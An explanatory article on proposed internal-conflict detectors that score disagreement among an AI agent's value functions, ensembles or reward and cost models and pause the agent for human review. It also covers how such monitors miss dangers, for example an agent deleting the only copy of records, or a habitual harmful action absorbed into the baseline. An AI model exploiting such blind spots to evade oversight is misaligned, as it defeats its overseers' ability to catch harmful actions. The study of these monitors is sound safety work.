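# Internal-conflict detectors for AI agents: measuring disagreement among an agent's parts and pausing for review

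## What an internal-conflict detector is

An internal-conflict detector is a proposed safety mechanism for AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. Before an agent acts, several of its parts may each evaluate the action. The detector measures how strongly those evaluations conflict and raises an alarm when the conflict passes a fixed limit, so that the agent pauses or a person reviews its plan. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of future AI that would work somewhat like a human brain, proposed this version of the idea in 2020. No deployed system is known to use it.

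Byrnes began with the example of a human personal assistant, Ahmed, who generally tries to help his employer. Some situations surprise and confuse Ahmed, and others leave him torn about what to do. In either case, his employer would want him to act conservatively, doing only what he considers clearly good in all respects, or better still to stop and ask. Byrnes wanted the same behaviour from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Working out what an AGI is conflicted about, and why, might take breakthroughs in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Byrnes thought it would be much easier to recognise that a conflict exists, and that a simple monitor could do this and then run some special-purpose code. If he is right, engineers could build such a monitor well before anyone can read an AGI's plans.

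### Confusion and conflict

Confusion, in Byrnes's sense, concerns facts. The kind of AGI he has in mind contains many small predictive models of the world, and it is confused when two models with good records make incompatible predictions about the same circumstance. For example, a falling stationary rock is impossible to picture because "falling" means the rock is moving and "stationary" means it is still.

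Conflict concerns evaluations. In machine learning, reward is the number that training pushes an agent to increase, and a value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. In Byrnes's account of the brain, a group of structures called the basal ganglia acts like a value function, storing a reward prediction for each pattern of activity in the frontal lobe, where plans form. These predictions attach to pieces of plans. Putting on a sock, for example, combines hand movements, knowledge of how a sock stretches and the expectation of warmer feet. A person has met each piece many times but never this exact combination. The brain therefore has a stored prediction for each piece and none for the whole, so it has to combine those predictions somehow.

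A plan contains a conflict when at least one piece of it carries a very high reward prediction and at least one other carries a very negative one. Byrnes's example is the trolley problem, in which a person can save several lives by an action that kills someone else. "I will save lives" carries a very high reward prediction, while "I will take an action that directly causes someone to die" carries a very negative one. Both descriptions are true of the same act and consistent with each other. More information may not resolve such a conflict, though it can resolve confusion.

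Combining evaluations can also hide a conflict. If two pieces of a plan score +10 and −10, their average is 0, the same as for two pieces that each score 0, although the first plan is a dilemma and the second is a matter of indifference. A detector therefore has to read the evaluations before the agent combines them, so it can't work on an agent that exposes only a final score.

Byrnes thought conflict mattered more for safety than confusion. Confusion may be harmless, such as a narrow misunderstanding about how proteins move. He expected conflict to arise when an AGI with broadly sensible values thinks of a strange plan that is very good by some of those values and unacceptable by others.

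Byrnes also saw a problem with his own idea, since opposed predictions may not stay opposed. Where an agent learns from a single reward, each piece of a plan either predicts that reward correctly or does not, so learning should push the pieces towards agreement. Byrnes suspected that human brains do some of this immediately. Someone who pictures Hitler being kind to his dog, for example, may think slightly better of Hitler or slightly worse of dog-lovers. A conflict could then fade before a monitor detected it. The conflict in the trolley case might persist, because the reward a person feels depends on which aspect they are thinking about, and their evaluation can keep switching. Byrnes believed that detection should still work, but he was not certain, and he described the proposal as vague, half-baked speculation and one piece of a very incomplete story.

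### Four telltale signs

In later writing on how to control a brain-like AGI, Byrnes gave the system a set of Thought Assessors, separate learned functions that each score a plan on one question. Some concern safety (does this plan avoid deceiving anyone?) and some the task (will it lead to a better solar panel?). Others would only help programmers see what the plan is about. He also listed four possible signs that the AGI has reached an edge case, a situation where its learned preferences break down.

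- An evaluator's prediction has a wide variance. Here a single evaluator is uncertain, and all of them could be uncertain without any two being opposed, so this is not in itself a sign of conflict.
- The evaluators diverge in new and unexpected ways. This can be a sign of conflict, and it is the closest of the four to the trolley example.
- The reward-prediction error, the gap between how good things turn out and how good the agent predicted they would be, flips between positive and negative while the agent attends to different aspects of one plan. This is conflict too, spread out over time.
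- The world-model settles into a state that it would previously have rated as very improbable. Byrnes read this as confusion.

The sign about diverging evaluators covers only divergence that is "new and unexpected." A solar-panel evaluator and an honesty evaluator measure different things, so they will give different numbers for most ordinary plans. A difference counts as internal conflict only when both evaluations are strong and they oppose each other.

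Byrnes was cautiously optimistic that a simple algorithm could catch edge cases, but said he had no good idea what should happen after that. He described these as among his most lightly held opinions. He reported no experiments on any of the four signs, so they are only suggestions about where to look.

### The working parts

A working detector needs components to read, a score, a threshold and a response. For example, an agent told to free up space on a company's server might consider deleting a folder of old backups.

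A component is any part of the agent whose evaluation of an action engineers can read separately. It might be one of several value functions, each for a different sub-objective, which is something engineers train or build the agent to pursue, such as finishing the task or avoiding harm. It might be one member of an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task so that engineers can compare their outputs. Or it might be the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. Value functions for different sub-objectives can conflict in Byrnes's sense, but members of an ensemble share one objective, so their disagreement may mean only that the training data did not determine the answer. Suppose the server agent has two value functions on a scale from −1 to +1. The one for the task rates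 the deletion at +0.9, and the one for avoiding harm rates it at −0.8.

The conflict score is a single number, calculated from these outputs, that rises as the components disagree more strongly. The obvious choice is the distance between the two ratings, which is 1.7 here. This measure is crude because two components that both rate an action favourably, at +1.0 and +0.1, still differ by 0.9.

The threshold is the conflict score above which the detector raises an alarm. Byrnes pointed out that if the threshold is too low, the AGI can no longer do anything, and if it is too high, the detector lets important cases through. A false alarm is an alarm on a harmless action, and a missed danger is a harmful action that raises no alarm. Both definitions depend on whether the action is harmful, not on whether the components conflict. If the backups are redundant, an alarm about deleting them is a false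 alarm even though the conflict was genuine. If the backups are the only copy of the company's records and both components rate the deletion at +0.9, a detector working as designed gives a score of zero and the deletion goes ahead.

The response comes last. It could be a pause, a refusal or a question to a human supervisor. Byrnes sketched several options and warned that programmers whose agent was paralysed would keep reducing its caution.

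### Two precursors

The idea of halting on a contradiction predates Byrnes's proposal and goes back at least to Soar, a software architecture for building agents that dates from the early 1980s. A Soar agent acts by selecting operators, which are single steps of any kind, from adding two numbers to driving a robot forward. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that independent rules fire in parallel and add preferences to a shared memory, such as that one operator is acceptable, that another should be rejected, or that A is better than B. Once no more rules fire, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to try to pick an operator.

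John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, who described the Soar architecture in 1987, expected its rules to contradict one another because nothing forces separate rules to agree. For example, one rule might rank operator A above operator B while another ranks B above A. If no other preference settles the choice, Soar selects nothing and reaches what is called an impasse. It then opens a subproblem, now called a substate, in which the agent looks for knowledge that would settle the choice. The Soar manual gives the example of a lookahead search that compares the candidate operators. When the search produces a preference that resolves the conflict, Soar closes the subproblem and resumes the original task.

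In Soar's 1987 design, if one rule marks an operator as acceptable and another marks it for rejection, the rejection wins and no impasse follows. Soar therefore pauses to deliberate when rules rank two actions in contradictory ways, but not when they disagree about a single action, which is the situation Byrnes's detector is for.

The early design also distinguished a conflict from a tie, where the preferences do not contradict each other but are too few to decide the matter. Laird's 2022 account lists ties and conflicts as one type of impasse. Merging them does little harm in Soar, because the remedy for both is further reasoning. A safety detector that merged them would call a supervisor whenever an agent could not choose between two harmless options. Soar also has no score for how severe a contradiction between rankings is, and the agent normally works through the impasse on its own. The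 contradictions are between rules, which may or may not serve different sub-objectives.

The precursor for scoring conflict comes from neuroscience. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) asked how the brain detects that a task needs more deliberate control. Existing theories described what control does once it is active, but not what triggers it. They proposed a monitor that measures conflict in information processing and passes the result to the systems that exert control, and they cited Soar as an earlier appearance of this idea. They linked the monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Brain scans had found this area more active when, for example, people had to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green (the Stroop task).

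Conflict, in their definition, is the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations. They wanted a measure that rises with the strength of the competing representations and with their number, and that peaks when the competitors are equally active. They chose a quantity called energy, from John Hopfield's 1982 work on neural networks. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, write it as

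conflict = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

where *a* is the activity of a unit that stands for one response and *w* is the weight of the connection between two units. Incompatible responses inhibit each other, so *w* is negative and the minus sign makes the total positive. With two responses the formula reduces to the product of their activations, scaled by the strength of the inhibition. Set that scale to 1. If "red" has an activation of 0.8 and "green" has 0, the conflict is 0. If "green" rises to 0.1 the conflict is 0.08, and if both stand at 0.8 it is 0.64.

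Botvinick and colleagues added a unit that computes this number to an existing computer model of the Stroop task. Like the brain area, the unit was more active for mismatched colour words than for matching or neutral ones. This match is more impressive because they kept the model's original settings, but they acknowledged choosing models that share their theory's basic assumptions.

*A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* gives an example showing that the formula can score balanced and unbalanced responses the same. Two responses at 0.3 each give a product of 0.09, and so do responses at 0.1 and 0.9. This is probably tolerable for a detector that should react only to strong opposition, because two responses at 0.9 each score 0.81. A bigger problem is that Botvinick and colleagues scored competition between two possible responses, whereas internal conflict consists of opposed evaluations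 of one action. The formula could be adapted by multiplying the strength of support for the action by the strength of opposition to it. The server agent's deletion would then score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and an action that both components rate favourably would score 0. The brain research does not test this adaptation.

Conflict can also appear too late to stop an action. Yeung and colleagues simulated a task in which people identify a letter surrounded by distracting letters. Nearly all the conflict on correct trials came before the response, but on error trials it surged afterwards, and the difference between the two kinds of trial peaked about 80 milliseconds after the response. The surge occurred because the model had responded before it finished processing the letters, and further processing then activated the correct answer in competition with the wrong one. This late conflict was enough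 to detect errors about as reliably as human participants do, but to use it to stop an action, an agent would have to hold each action back until all its components had finished their evaluations.

*The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks*, a review, describes it as highly debated whether the anterior cingulate cortex detects response conflict or something else, such as time on task or the likelihood of error. *The expected value of control* (Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, 2013), which shares two authors with the original theory, proposes a broader one that aims to explain the area's part in reward processing and action selection as well. An engineer can compute the energy formula whichever theory is right, but any conflict score may also be measuring something other than conflict. If it tracks how difficult an action is, the detector will raise alarms on actions that are hard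 but harmless.

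## Disagreement between objectives that are kept separate

A detector is easiest to build for an agent that has one value function per sub-objective, because the agent's evaluations are separate from the start. The value functions also learn from different rewards, which avoids the problem Byrnes worries about, that learning from a single reward would make a conflict fade. For example, training doesn't push a component that predicts data loss and one that predicts task progress towards the same number.

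### Adding up the values

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent of this kind from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function and its own learning process. For every available action, each subagent reports a Q-value, which is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action now and then carries on as usual. Later rewards normally count for less. A central arbitrator adds up the reports and picks the action with the highest total:

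Q(s, a) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action and *i* numbers the subagents. After the agent acts, each subagent receives its own reward and updates its estimates, and the cycle repeats. Russell and Zimdars preferred this design to ones in which subagents only recommend actions. It also suits a detector better, because a recommendation alone doesn't show how strongly a subagent favours an action.

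The difficulty lies in "carries on as usual." A subagent doesn't control what the agent does next, so its estimates depend on what it assumes about later actions. There are two standard learning rules, and they make different assumptions:

- Sarsa moves the estimate towards rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′), where rᵢ is the subagent's reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the whole agent actually takes there.
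- Q-learning moves it towards rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′), which assumes that the agent will next take whichever action is best for this one subagent.

Russell and Zimdars showed that an agent made up of subagents learns the best policy (its rule for choosing actions) if every subagent uses Sarsa, but behaves suboptimally if they use Q-learning.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example of how the second rule fails. An agent stands between two goals. Component 1 gets a reward if the agent goes left, component 2 gets one if the agent goes right, and either move ends the episode. The agent can also stay put for no reward. If both rewards are 1 and γ is 0.9, each component values staying at 0.9 under Q-learning, because the value is calculated as if the agent will go to that component's goal on the next step. The two values for staying add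 up to 1.8, while the values for going to either goal add up to 1, so the agent stays put forever.

A detector that scores the difference between the two components' ratings would miss this conflict. Both rate the chosen action at 0.9, so the score is zero even though their objectives are opposed. If the components instead learn the values of the policy the agent actually follows, and that policy goes left, component 2 values staying at 0. The total for staying falls to 0.9, and the agent moves. The components rate going left at 1 and 0, so the score shows their disagreement.

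Sarsa has a smaller flaw, which is that its estimates include the reward lost to random actions taken to explore during training, even after exploration has stopped. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) avoided this by updating every component on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total value. They proved that the component values converge to the correct ones for agents that store a separate number for each situation and action. In a small grid world where they could calculate the true values, their rule and Sarsa both ended up with almost no error, while components that learned independently by Q-learning had large errors. The agent with independent components stood directly below a treasure chest and walked into a wall until the episode ended, because its gold component was calculated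 as if the agent could still fetch some gold first.

### Two conflict scores

With correct component values, the distance between two ratings extends to any number of components as the spread, the highest value minus the lowest:

spread(a) = maxᵢ Qᵢ(a) − minᵢ Qᵢ(a)

Another is regret, which belongs to a component. It is the value of the component's favourite action minus its value for the action *a* that the agent has chosen:

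regretᵢ(a) = max_b Qᵢ(b) − Qᵢ(a)

Suppose an agent has components for completing its task, keeping data safe and following rules. It is short of disk space and can delete old backups or ask for more space.

| Action | Task | Data safety | Rule-following | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old backups | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Ask for more space | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

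The arbitrator selects deletion, which has the higher average and therefore the higher total. Deletion scores highest for the task and rule-following components, so their regrets are 0. Asking for space scores highest for the data-safety component, so its regret is 0.3 − (−0.5) = 0.8. If the agent asked for space instead, the regrets would be 0.6 for the task component, 0.5 for the rule-following component and 0 for the data-safety component.

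A detector has to look at each regret separately rather than add them together. The regrets total 0.8 for deletion and 1.1 for asking, so a detector that used the total would treat the cautious option as the greater conflict. If the arbitrator adds up values, the action it picks always has the lowest total regret, because an action's total regret is a fixed amount (the sum of every component's best value) minus the action's total value. A high regret on data safety should probably also worry a supervisor more than a high regret on the task.

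Spread can also be large when regret is zero or close to it. If deletion were the only action available, every regret would be 0 and the spread would still be 1.4. A component that gives nearly the same large value to every action would also make the spread large for every action, while its own regret stayed near zero. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates such a component, which contributes a lot to the total but has almost no effect on which action the agent chooses.

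MacGlashan and colleagues propose a measure called influence for robots whose actions are continuous, such as the force applied at a joint. Influence is roughly how much removing one component from the total would change the next adjustment to the agent's action. It shows which components are steering the agent, but it doesn't measure conflict, since a component can have high influence even when all the others push the action in the same direction.

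### The problem of units

Suppose the data-safety component used a scale ten times larger. Its ratings become −5.0 for deletion and 3.0 for asking, although nothing about the backups has changed. The averages are now −1.1 for deletion and 1.2 for asking, so the agent asks for more space. The spread rises from 1.4 to 5.9 for deletion and from 0 to 2.7 for asking. A detector with a threshold of 2 would now raise an alarm when the agent asks, whereas before it would not have raised one even for deletion. The data-safety component's regret about deletion rises from 0.8 to 8.0.

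Another weakness of spread is that it depends on where each scale's zero is set. Adding 1 to both of the original data-safety ratings makes them 0.5 and 1.3. The agent still chooses deletion, and all the regrets stay the same. But the spread of deletion drops to 0.4 and the spread of asking rises to 1.0, so asking now has the larger spread instead of deletion. Regret only compares a component's ratings with each other, so a shift in the component's zero cancels out.

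Agents that add up their components' values can perform worse when those values are in different units. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) simulated a rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf, with one component for each goal. They multiplied the wolf component's rewards by ten, as might happen if a programmer reused a component someone else had written. The rabbit that added up its components' values then settled at a lower score. They fixed this with an arbitrator that learns from a separate reward which component to follow in each situation, and the change of scale didn't hurt its performance. The arbitrator fixes the agent's choices, but a spread computed from the same components would still depend on their units.

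One proof treats an agent as a society of components and applies Kenneth Arrow's voting theorem to show that, with three or more actions, no arbitrator can meet five reasonable conditions at once. Two of these conditions are that rescaling a component must not change the choice and that no component always gets its way. The proof limits how an agent can choose actions, but a detector only has to detect large disagreements, which it can do without comparing one component's units with another's. Engineers could divide each component's regret by its usual regret. If data safety usually has a regret of 0.1, a regret of 0.8 is eight times the usual. If its scale were multiplied by ten, the figures would be 1.0 and 8.0, and the ratio would still be eight, provided that the agent made its choices the same way as before.

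### Showing a reviewer the trade-off

An alarm is more useful if the reviewer can see which objectives are involved. Juozapaitis and colleagues designed their method to show this, although they wanted to explain agents rather than stop them. To explain why an agent prefers one action to another, they subtract the component values of the second action from those of the first. Subtracting the values for asking from those for deletion gives +0.6 for the task, −0.8 for data safety and +0.5 for rule-following. A bar chart of these numbers shows a reviewer what the agent expects to gain and lose.

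For agents with many components, the method picks out a minimal sufficient explanation. It first adds up the disadvantages of the preferred action, here 0.8. It then finds the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them. The task's 0.6 isn't enough alone, so the set also includes rule-following, which brings the total to 1.1. Last, it finds the smallest set of disadvantages that makes each of those advantages necessary. Here that is data safety, since its 0.8 would outweigh the task's 0.6 if rule-following were missing. A reviewer would learn that the agent would not delete the backups if its rule-following component were neutral between the two actions, and could check whether the rules really favour deletion.

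The charts can also reveal faulty components. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning, almost entirely governed the decisions of agents that landed well. Near the ground, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the components for velocity and distance to the pad decided the agents' actions. In the agent whose components learned independently, components that could only give penalties had large positive predictions, an error the researchers traced to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network during training. A detector using those components would have reported conflicts and agreements caused by the error. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder version, in which predictions for a crash penalty drifted above zero, and prevented it by constraining the sign of the predictions.

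Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested bars of this kind on non-experts in *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals* and found that the bars helped them understand the agent. Spotting a dangerous plan among many ordinary ones is harder than understanding one decision.

More recent evidence suggests that separate measurements carry useful information, though it concerns the design of machine-learning models, not an agent's evaluations of its own actions. In *ConflictGuide*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied AI coding agents that repeatedly edit a model's training code and usually see only one performance score. When the researchers also showed the agent measurements of two competing behaviours, the share of edits that improved both rose from 7.2% to 13.1%, and the share that worsened both fell from 29.0% to 20.7%. They introduced the measurements only after progress had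 slowed, because showing them from the start had narrowed the search in an earlier trial.

An agent can keep its objectives separate without becoming less capable. On eight simulated control tasks, MacGlashan and colleagues compared a standard learning algorithm with versions that learned a separate value function for each part of the reward. A simple version did clearly worse than the standard algorithm, but after two changes to how it learned, it did slightly better overall. The method requires a reward that is already a weighted sum of separate parts, which designers of simulated robots often have.

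### Separate reward and cost models for language models

Developers of language models have kept objectives apart too, though mainly during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. RLHF usually uses a single score, but *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used two, one from a reward model for helpfulness and one from a cost model for harm.

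In one example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other answers in full. The full answer gets a high rating for helpfulness but a bad one for harm. The sub-objectives conflict because their scores rank the two responses in opposite orders.

Annotators also agreed more often when asked about helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53% of the time, respectively) than when asked for a single overall preference (61.65%). When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the overall preferences, it became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than it did with separate scores.

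During training, the language model maximises its average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. It does this by minimising

−J_R + λJ_C

where J_R is the average reward, J_C is the average cost measured against the limit, and λ is a penalty weight. The algorithm raises λ when responses are too harmful and lowers it when they are safe enough. Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Extreme weights sacrificed one objective to the other, and moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight. Over three rounds of training, the share of responses that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Some of that may be due to the adversarial prompts that researchers added from the second round.

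The method can miss conflict in a single response because it limits only the average cost. Dai and colleagues first required every response to be safe, but switched to limiting the average because the strict constraint was hard to enforce. If the limit is zero and four responses have costs of +2, −1, −1 and −1, their average of −0.25 is within the limit even though one response is clearly harmful. The method also uses the two scores before deployment, so a developer who wanted a detector would have to keep both models running and flag responses with a high reward and a high cost.

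The problem of units would return at that point. The reward model learns only from comparisons, so adding a constant to all its scores would fit the data equally well, and a reward of zero has no particular meaning. Dai and colleagues gave the cost model extra training on which responses were harmful, so its zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. In their tests, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds put 85.83% of responses on the right side of that boundary, so a detector that relied on it would start with the wrong sign about one time in seven.

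Later work has mostly kept the two models and changed the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the original method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and seeks one that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) starts from the same two models and, as its full title indicates, uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) comes closest to a detector. It leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model is generating its answer. The method therefore uses both evaluations at the moment when an alarm would be useful, but it uses them to steer the answer rather than to pause and call a person.

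### Ordinary trade-offs and alarming conflicts

The main objection to all these scores is that every real choice involves trade-offs. Designers give an agent several sub-objectives because they expect them to diverge, and one that never diverged from the others would be redundant. A purchase, for example, helps with the task but uses up some of the budget, and nobody wants an alarm for every purchase.

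Language-model data support the same conclusion. *BeaverTails* (2023), a paper describing a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harm, reports that the helpfulness reward had no significant correlation with whether people had labelled a response safe. This is useful for anyone who wants two components that carry different information. It also means that harmful responses earned about as much helpfulness reward as safe ones on average, so strongly opposed scores may well be common on prompts like these.

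A better detector would look for disagreement that is unusual for the situation, as in Byrnes's sign about diverging evaluators. A simple version compares each spread with past spreads in similar situations:

unusualness = (spread − usual spread) / standard deviation of past spreads

Suppose the disk-space agent deletes old files every week on one server, and the spread for these deletions averages 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A spread of 1.4 then scores 1, which is unremarkable. On a server where routine choices average 0.4 with the same standard deviation, the same spread scores 5. This correction also works for regret and, like the ratio above, removes the effect of a component's units.

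MacGlashan and colleagues come closest to a demonstration, with a simulated two-legged robot crossing rough ground. For most of one run, the component for moving forward influenced the robot's actions far more than the component for not falling. This order reversed twice. The first time, the robot was in danger of falling into a pit, and the forward component became dominant again once the robot had steadied itself. The second time, the robot had got stuck and could no longer move forward. A monitor that flagged changes in the dominant component would have caught both moments. But this is a single run, and it illustrates a measure of influence rather than conflict. The robot also recovered at the pit without help, so a pause there would have gained nothing.

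This work does not test whether unusual disagreement identifies dangerous actions any better than raw spread, and there are reasons for doubt. Engineers have to decide which past situations count as similar. If the category is too broad, ordinary deletions look unusual compared with the agent's other work, and if it is too narrow, there is no history to compare with. New but harmless tasks will also produce unusual disagreement. The most serious problem is that a bad habit becomes part of the baseline. If an agent has spent months deleting valuable backups, its history will be full of high data-safety regrets, and the next deletion will look normal. Engineers could build the baseline only from actions that people have reviewed and judged harmless, but this would take more human labour and cover fewer situations.

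## Disagreement between models trained for the same task

Many agents have no separate value functions to compare. Engineers can still get several evaluations of an action, without splitting the reward into parts, by training an ensemble of models for the same task. Several research groups have tested such systems with a person who takes over when the models disagree. But disagreement in an ensemble is mainly a sign of missing knowledge rather than a conflict between objectives.

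Members of an ensemble usually start training from different random settings, and engineers may also give each one a different random sample of the data. Training fits them all to the examples, so their outputs are nearly identical in familiar situations. Many functions fit the examples equally well but differ far from them, and each model may learn a different one.

Suppose the server agent has three networks that estimate how much an action helps the task and three that estimate how well it avoids harm, all scored from −1 to +1. The agent is considering whether to delete each of two folders. Nobody needs the contents of the first, but it may be only a shortcut to files on another disk, in which case deleting it would free no space. The second holds the only copy of the company's records.

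| Folder to delete | Task networks | Harm-avoidance networks |
|---|---|---|
| Possible shortcut | 0.9, 0.1, −0.7 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Only copy of the records | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 |

The task networks disagree about the possible shortcut because they lack a fact, which the agent could find by opening the folder. The objectives don't conflict there, since their averages are 0.1 and 0.2. For the company's records, the networks for each objective agree among themselves, but the two objectives are strongly opposed, and opening the folder would not change that.

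An ensemble that learned a single combined reward would miss the conflict over the records, because every member would rate the deletion at about 0.05, the average of 0.9 and −0.8. An agent with a separate ensemble for each objective could measure missing knowledge by the spread within each ensemble, and conflict by the distance between the ensembles' averages.

### A second network as a check

Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, paired an AI system with a second one trained independently for the same task, and called in a person when the two disagreed. The method needs only each system's final output, so unlike Byrnes's detector, it works on a commercial product whose internals are inaccessible.

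Their first test used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The main system was the image-recognition network ResNet-50, and the second was an older one, VGG-16. A photograph went to a person whenever the two networks' first guesses differed. The top-1 error is the share of photographs with a wrong first guess, and the top-5 error is the share whose correct label is not among the five best guesses.

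| Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| Both networks combined, no person | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| Person checks random photographs | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Person checks disagreements | 10.7% | 2.8% |

The networks disagreed on 11,645 of the 50,000 photographs, so cutting the error from 8.0% to 2.8% required a human reviewer to look at 23.3% of them. Fridman and colleagues did not test real reviewers here and assumed that the reviewer was always right. That assumption accounts for 1.8 of the 5.2 percentage points of improvement, because sending the same number of random photographs to a perfect reviewer cuts the error to 6.2%.

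The number of false alarms can be calculated from the reported precision and recall. ResNet-50 made about 4,000 top-5 errors. Disagreement caught 64.6% of them, or roughly 2,580, and missed the other 1,420. About 9,060 alarms, 78% of the total, were false by the top-5 measure, affecting about one in five of ResNet-50's correct answers. The false-alarm rate is this high partly because the alarm depends only on the first guess, while the top-5 measure accepts any of five. By the stricter top-1 measure, 62.4% of the alarms were for real errors.

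An early draft of the paper claimed that disagreement was enough to "arbitrarily improve" accuracy with human help. Fridman and colleagues removed the word "arbitrarily" from the version published in 2019. The weaker claim fits the results better, because the person never sees an error on which both networks agree.

The second test, on driving, paired the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, as the main system, with a neural network that predicted steering angles from video. The researchers had 420 hours of Autopilot driving from 16 cars. Their detector took the difference between the two steering angles 30 times a second, counting 10 degrees as 1, and added up the differences over one second. The threshold was a total of 10, or an average gap of about 3.3 degrees. The neural network had learned from periods when Autopilot was steering, so it was less independent of Autopilot than a network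 trained on other driving would have been.

Fridman and colleagues checked the alarms against 6,500 disengagements, moments when the driver took back control or Autopilot gave it up. Their abstract says the detector predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators had labelled as challenging. According to the body of the paper, however, the researchers sampled one-second windows evenly from disengagement periods and ordinary driving, then averaged the share of disengagement windows the detector missed and the share of ordinary windows it flagged. This average error rate was 9.6%, so 90.4% is the average accuracy across the two kinds of window, not the share of disengagements caught. The paper gives the separate false-alarm rate only as a point on a graph.

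If both error rates were 9.6%, about four out of five flagged seconds would be false alarms. A disengagement period lasts six seconds, so 6,500 of them fill about 11 of the 420 hours, or 2.6% of the driving. In an average hour, the detector would correctly flag about 84 seconds and wrongly flag about 337. A car that braked at every alarm would be unusable, but a driver might tolerate false alarms that only displayed a message on a screen. The researchers built that kind of display into a Tesla Model S and report that it appeared to work reliably in a rush-hour demonstration.

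Both image networks are trained to name the object, and both steering systems are trained to keep the car in its lane, so neither test involves a conflict of objectives.

### Robots that hand over control

Roboticists used ensembles to decide when a learning robot should let a human or another expert take over. They started from DAgger, a training method in which a novice system imitates an expert. The novice sometimes acts on its own, the expert supplies the correct action for each situation it encounters, and the novice retrains on the enlarged dataset. Letting the novice act produces informative data but can badly damage the robot.

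Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, made the novice an ensemble and let it act only if it met two conditions:

- the discrepancy rule, which requires the squared distance between the ensemble's average action and the expert's action to be at most τ
- the doubt rule, which requires the variance of the members' actions to be at most χ

If either condition failed, the expert acted. The doubt rule measures disagreement within the novice, while the discrepancy rule compares the novice with the expert and so needs the expert's answer.

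They compared the rules on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced, using an ensemble of ten networks. The variance grew with distance from the training data, so the doubt rule let the novice act only near familiar situations. The discrepancy rule also let it act in scattered, often dangerous situations where its action happened to match the expert's. With thresholds fixed in advance, the pendulum never reached a state from which the expert could not recover it in 30 repetitions of six training rounds under the doubt rule, but it sometimes did under the discrepancy rule at both thresholds tested. On a simulated running robot, training with the doubt rule also produced a better novice for the same loss of performance during training.

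These results depend on an assumption, stated by Menda and colleagues, that unfamiliar situations are the dangerous ones. This is reasonable if the expert keeps well away from danger, but it fails where the task requires the expert to go close to danger repeatedly. The novice then has plenty of data from those situations, so its members agree and the doubt rule lets it act even though a small mistake would be serious.

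Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, addressed this weakness with a second trigger. Their robot hands over control if either the ensemble's variance or its estimated risk is high. Risk is 1 minus a learned estimate of the probability that the robot will complete the task from its present state, with later success counting for less. For example, an ensemble trained on many attempts to place an object on a crowded shelf may agree about what to do, while the risk estimate is high because such attempts often fail.

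In the main test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Hoque and colleagues trained the robot with each trigger alone and with both. They measured how often it succeeded in 100 trials without help and in 20 trials with a person available.

| Trigger for handing over | Success without help | Success with help | Human actions per training episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble variance only | 49/100 | 18/20 | 7.8 |
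| Estimated risk only | 49/100 | 12/20 | 35.1 |
| Either | 73/100 | 20/20 | 43.6 |

The combination did best, but it also gave the robot far more human demonstrations than variance alone did, which may explain some of the gain from 49 to 73. The extra demonstrations don't explain all of it, because the robot that used risk alone had nearly as many and succeeded only 49 times. When a person was available, variance alone did much better than risk alone, so it was a useful signal of when to ask for help. The researchers aimed for each trigger to apply in 1% of time steps, and the measured rates were 1.15% for variance and 0.79% for risk.

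Ten people also supervised three simulated robots at once while playing a memory game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for the best earlier methods, and asked for help 7.9 times, compared with 10.0 or more. A physical surgical robot routed a cable around pegs successfully in 12 of 15 trials alone and in all 15 with help. Neither experiment tested variance alone, so the results support the combined method but don't show how much the ensemble contributed.

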